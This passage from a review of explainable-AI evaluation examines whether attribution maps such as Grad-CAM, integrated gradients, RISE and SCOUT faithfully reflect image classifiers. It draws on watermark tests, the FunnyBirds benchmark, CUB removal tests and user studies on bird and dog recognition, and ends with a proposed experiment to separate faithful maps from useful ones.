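Clark and colleagues measured how strongly attribution maps highlighted a watermark by dividing the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. They computed this ratio for integrated gradients, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and two other gradient-based methods. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, but whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted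 the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and they resembled the output of an edge detector.

This is a serious problem for simpler planted-feature tests. If an experimenter had trained only the first group, all five methods would have appeared to detect the shortcut. A map that highlights a planted mark is convincing evidence only if the highlighting fades when the network does not use the mark.

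The experiment doesn't prove that every highlighted watermark was a mistake. A network may have to compensate for a watermark that covers part of the animal, and a watermark can affect the output of a network that never trained with it. Clark and colleagues' results would be stronger if they had compared each map with the change in that network's logit when the watermark is removed. They also took absolute values, which hide much of a map's dependence on the weights, and did not include Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE.

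### From invented birds to real ones

Artificial datasets are simpler than CUB in several ways. FunnyBirds parts have simple shapes and colours, and combining them at random prevents the systematic links between parts that real species have. Nearly all the classifiers also ignored the background objects, so the benchmark can't show how a method would behave on a network that uses the sea to recognise gulls. The FunnyBirds paper reports that adding photographic backgrounds and textured parts hardly changed the results, because the networks learned to ignore them. This suggests that surface realism matters little, but it doesn't test the effect of correlated parts or of backgrounds that help identify the species.

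Another difference is that the network trains on images with missing parts, which may lead it to treat the parts more independently than an ordinary classifier does. That would make its behaviour easier to summarise in a map. Some evidence suggests that such training need not change a network much. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), the FunnyBirds team fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs, half of which lacked one of 16 patches. ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class changed by an average of 0.049, whereas ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed by 0.133. But removing one patch alters an image less than removing up to five parts of a bird.

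The rankings of methods transfer less well. You compared several methods by the rank correlation between their scores and measured effects on three datasets. The FunnyBirds column uses the inpainted and textured fills, PartImageNet consists of photographs with annotated parts, and the ImageNet test removes square patches:

| Method | FunnyBirds | PartImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.179 |
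| Integrated gradients | 0.271 | 0.289 | 0.242 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | – | 0.341 |

The methods rank in exactly the opposite order on FunnyBirds and ImageNet. On PartImageNet, the scores for RISE and integrated gradients are too close to tell which is better. PartImageNet also uses real photographs, so the switch from parts to square patches may explain as much of the reversal as the switch from rendered birds to real objects.

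On both FunnyBirds and ImageNet photographs, choosing a network with small receptive fields apparently matters more than choosing between maps. BagNet is such a network, and its correctness on FunnyBirds corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the best general method on ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the 2024 paper reports 0.80 for BagNet and 0.26 for the best general method on ResNet-50. However, BagNet classifies ImageNet less accurately than ResNet-50, at 68% compared with 77%.

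On CUB itself, only three of the FunnyBirds methods appear in Zhang and McMillan's removal tests:

| Test | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds correctness, ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | RISE | Grad-CAM |
| CUB deletion, ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | RISE | Grad-CAM |
| CUB insertion, ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
| FunnyBirds correctness, VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
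| CUB deletion, VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | RISE |
| CUB insertion, VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | RISE | Integrated gradients |

FunnyBirds ranks the three methods in the same order as deletion for one network and as insertion for the other. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a match with one of two opposed tests could easily happen by chance.

Results on the part benchmarks conflict more clearly. In Kim and colleagues' test on CUB, CAM picked out differing parts much better than integrated gradients. On FunnyBirds, integrated gradients had far better contrastivity than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, and about the same on VGG-16. The scoring probably explains much of this. Kim and colleagues judged individual pixels, where noise lowers the score, while FunnyBirds adds up all the values within a part, which averages the noise away. This would be easy to check by summing the maps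 over regions grown from CUB's keypoints.

To justify relying on FunnyBirds, researchers could first make it gradually more like CUB by correlating the parts, letting the background predict the species, and reducing the share of training images with missing parts. They would measure how the methods rank at each step. They would then need a classifier with ordinary training and real bird photographs in which an editing model had changed the head, wing or background separately. If the FunnyBirds ranking of ten or more methods predicted how well their maps matched the measured changes in that classifier's logits, researchers could justify relying on FunnyBirds for that type of network. They would need to repeat this test for transformers, because *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to them.

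## Whether the maps help people tell classes apart

Unlike part annotations and removal tests, which score a map without a human viewer, user studies show people the map and measure whether it helps them. If a map marks the features that distinguish two species, someone who studies it should learn to tell them apart, or at least notice when the classifier has named the wrong bird.

### Teaching people to recognise birds

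Goyal and colleagues tested region swapping as a teaching aid. Volunteers saw photographs of two CUB species, labelled only Alpha and Bravo, with an example of each for comparison. After a wrong answer, they got one of three kinds of feedback: a message that the answer was wrong, a Grad-CAM map, or a pair of photographs with boxes around the regions the method would swap. After nine training photographs, they classified five new photographs from memory.

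The 26 volunteers were graduate students in machine learning, and each learned about six pairs of species. Their average test accuracy was 71.09% with the plain message, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 78.77% with region swapping. The evidence for this order is weak. Goyal and colleagues report that region swapping outperformed the plain message at a confidence level of 87%, and Grad-CAM at only 51%. If the two kinds of map taught equally well, a gap this large would occur about half the time. Nine more people, who knew nothing about machine learning, scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with region swapping, but none of them used Grad-CAM.

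The design also leaves the cause of any improvement unclear. The boxes left the rest of the bird visible, so learners could pick up differences outside them. The feedback included a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, which might have helped without any boxes. Learners who made no mistakes in training never saw a map.

Wang and Vasconcelos dealt with the first problem when they tested SCOUT. They darkened everything outside the highlighted regions and told learners to ignore the dark areas. They also chose a harder pair, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which vary a lot within each species and which colour alone doesn't separate. Before the lesson, every learner answered "don't know" to all 20 questions. They then studied ten pairs of photographs and took a test of 20 questions without that option:

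| What learners saw in the lesson | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SCOUT's regions | 95% |
| The whole photographs | 77% |
| Random regions | 60% |

The whole-photograph group learned much from ten labelled pairs without a map, so only the 18 points by which the SCOUT group beat them can be credited to SCOUT's maps. The random group rules out the possibility that any spotlight would help as much, perhaps by making people look harder. But this second control is rather easy to beat, because a random region may contain only leaves, and the learners, not knowing the regions were random, ignored most of the bird. The experiment had no group whose spotlight always fell on the head, which would have been harder to beat, and no Grad-CAM group.

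Wang and Vasconcelos don't say how many people took part. Even if many did, the result would still cover only one pair of species, and SCOUT may happen to have found the right mark for that pair.

Vandenhende and colleagues repeated the experiment with 155 pairs of species and 25 paid workers. They blurred everything outside the chosen region and hid the species names, since a name like "red-headed woodpecker" reveals the answer. With randomly chosen photographs, the workers' test accuracy was 80.5% with Vandenhende and colleagues' method, 77.4% with SCOUT and 76.7% with the method of Goyal and colleagues.

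SCOUT's 95% therefore looks like the result of a favourable pair, although the two studies also differed in their learners and displays. The larger study had no whole-photograph group, so it can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them taught people more than ordinary photographs would have.

Vandenhende and colleagues then picked photographs for which their method matched the same part in both birds more often than the other methods did. Accuracy rose slightly to 82.1% with their method but fell to 62.8% with SCOUT and 64.3% with Goyal and colleagues' method. They chose these photographs to exaggerate the difference, so the numbers don't describe typical performance. The results do suggest that mismatched parts confuse learners, who can't usefully compare a close-up of one bird's leg with a close-up of another bird's wing.

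This result shows that usefulness and faithfulness can differ, because the preference for matching parts makes the explanations better for teaching but moves them further from the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

There is still a good argument for using contrastive maps in teaching. *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition* points out that ordinary attribution maps ignore the student's wrong answer, while a contrastive map can use it as the rival class. But of these three experiments, only the one by Goyal and colleagues compared the two kinds of map, and it gave little evidence that either works better.

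### Why confidence is a weaker measure

Wang and colleagues showed 100 engineering students the model's answers for ImageNet pictures, with maps from CCE, Grad-CAM and a perturbation method called I-GOS. The students ranked the maps by how convincing they were and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their average confidence was 4.34 with CCE, 4.02 with Grad-CAM and 2.93 with I-GOS. Of the students, 92% said the contrastive explanation had improved their confidence.

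With 100 people, the differences between maps are statistically clear, but they only show which maps people found persuasive. In a test of accuracy, a map that misleads people lowers the score. Confidence ratings aren't checked against correct answers, so a map that made people equally sure of right and wrong predictions would score very well.

In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants who saw one prediction with its explanation found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. The study tested two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 participants. It used bird photographs for all four, and also ImageNet for the heat-map methods.

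In the study's main task, it was harder for participants to succeed by simply agreeing with the model. They saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to choose the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still valued the explanations, and wanted a model without them to be between 6.2 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it.

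*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely, and that it hides the similarity scores that prototype models use. The objection to ratings doesn't apply to the four-way choice, which has a correct answer. Hiding the scores could have made that choice harder for people shown explanations from prototype models, but not for those shown Grad-CAM maps.

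The 40% still doesn't measure faithfulness. Even if all four maps correctly show that the classifier looked at the crown, a person who doesn't know what colour the crown should be can't tell which species is right.

### Catching the classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, gave people more to go on. Each participant saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's prediction, its confidence score and three training pictures of the predicted class, then decided whether the prediction was right. One group worked with that alone, and each of the others also had one kind of explanation. The team tested 161 people on ImageNet and 159 on Stanford Dogs:

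| Extra help | ImageNet accuracy | Stanford Dogs accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

No explanation helped people on the dog images. Extremal perturbations and similar photographs made people perform significantly worse, while Grad-CAM made no significant difference. The team attributes this to heat maps often marking a broad area of the dog without singling out a feature that would identify the breed.

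These scores look odd because only a third of the photographs were correctly classified. Another third were misclassified, and the rest were adversarial examples, which the network also got wrong. Someone who rejected every prediction would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs. The team also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs, with correct and incorrect classifications in their usual proportions. On the dogs, people shown similar photographs had the best result, 82.9%. A rule that accepted every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.5 reached 81.1%, and people shown heat maps did worse than the rule.

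The outlines came from a separate network that finds conspicuous objects and has no access to the classifier, so they can be faithful to it only by accident. Yet they helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did on both datasets. One reason may be that people who saw the outlines rejected more predictions, which makes their judgments more accurate when most predictions are wrong. A map's usefulness in this task is therefore not evidence that it reflects the classifier.

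Nguyen and colleagues also correlated people's accuracy with the maps' scores on the pointing game and on two measures of overlap with the box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbations on both datasets. A map that highlights the dog is therefore not noticeably more helpful than one that doesn't. The participants were not dog experts, and experts might make better use of a highlighted muzzle.

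A later study, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), tested 355 people on CUB. Its classifiers shortlist 50 similar training photographs, rank them again by five pairs of matching patches, and predict the most common species among the top 20. The matched patches also serve as the explanation. People found these patches more useful than similar photographs chosen by whole-image comparison, and were better at rejecting wrong predictions with them than with any other explanation in the study. Using the classifier's predictions where its confidence was high and people's decisions for the rest was more accurate than relying on either alone.

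None of the groups saw a heat map, so the study doesn't show whether matched patches are better than attribution maps. The study is still encouraging because the displayed patches do help determine the prediction. The classifier compares deep features, though, so leakage remains a problem.

### Useful maps and faithful maps

A map can teach people a real difference between two species that the classifier never used. Suppose the species differ in both head and wing, and consider two classifiers, one that relies on the head and one that relies on the water behind the bird:

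| The classifier relies on | The map marks | Is the map faithful? | Does it teach people about the birds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Head | Yes | Yes |
| Head | Wing | No | Yes |
| Water | Water | Yes | No |
| Water | Head | No | Yes |

Two unfaithful maps get top scores in a teaching experiment, while a faithful one, which highlights the water, fails. Even the faithful map may pass if species and scenery are linked in the test photographs as they are in the training ones, because learners can then pick up the shortcut from the map and score well without learning anything about birds.

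The parts that help people may also differ from those that help a network. In the CUB study, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the patches that one classifier had chosen with up to five parts that bird guides recommend: beak, neck, right wing, right foot and tail. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5%, though some of the drop may be due to photographs that hide one of these parts.

Good teaching results provide some evidence about a model. Grad-CAM and SCOUT are not given a list of field marks, so if their maps taught people to distinguish many pairs of species, some differing in the head and others in the wing, the information would almost certainly have come from the trained network. That would suggest that the network had learned the differences, but not that it relied on them for a given photograph.

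When the maps don't help people tell classes apart, the result is harder to interpret, because the map may be unfaithful, the classifier may use the background, the grid may be too coarse, or the difference may be too subtle for a beginner to see. Elisha and colleagues sensibly treat usefulness for a task, such as debugging a model or educating a user, as something to measure alongside faithfulness.

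### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate the two, researchers would have to change what the classifier uses while keeping the birds the same. They could take two species that differ in head and wing and train one classifier on photographs edited so that only the head distinguishes the species, and another on photographs edited so that only the wing does. To confirm that the classifiers use different parts, they would edit each part in new photographs and measure how much the gap between the two species' logits changes.

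One group of learners would then study maps from the head classifier, and another would study maps of the same photographs from the wing classifier. Both groups might do equally well on ordinary birds, so the test should include edited birds with the head of one species and the wing of the other. If the maps are faithful and people learn from them, the first group should identify the edited birds by the head and the second by the wing. If the method always marks the head, both groups will identify them by the head.

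The researchers could also ask people to predict the classifier's answer instead of naming the species. This would work even for a mixed bird, which has no correct species, because the predictions can be checked against each classifier's output. For comparison, some participants should see whole photographs without a map, some an outline of the bird, and some, without knowing it, maps from the wrong classifier. Only if people shown the correct classifier's maps did better than that last group would the study show that the maps had taught them something about that particular classifier. The study would need many species pairs, since a single pair can give a result as flattering as SCOUT's 95%.

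Comparing the maps with the measured effects of the edits would answer much of the question of whether the maps are faithful before anyone took the test. The researchers would still need participants to find out whether a faithful map helps people.
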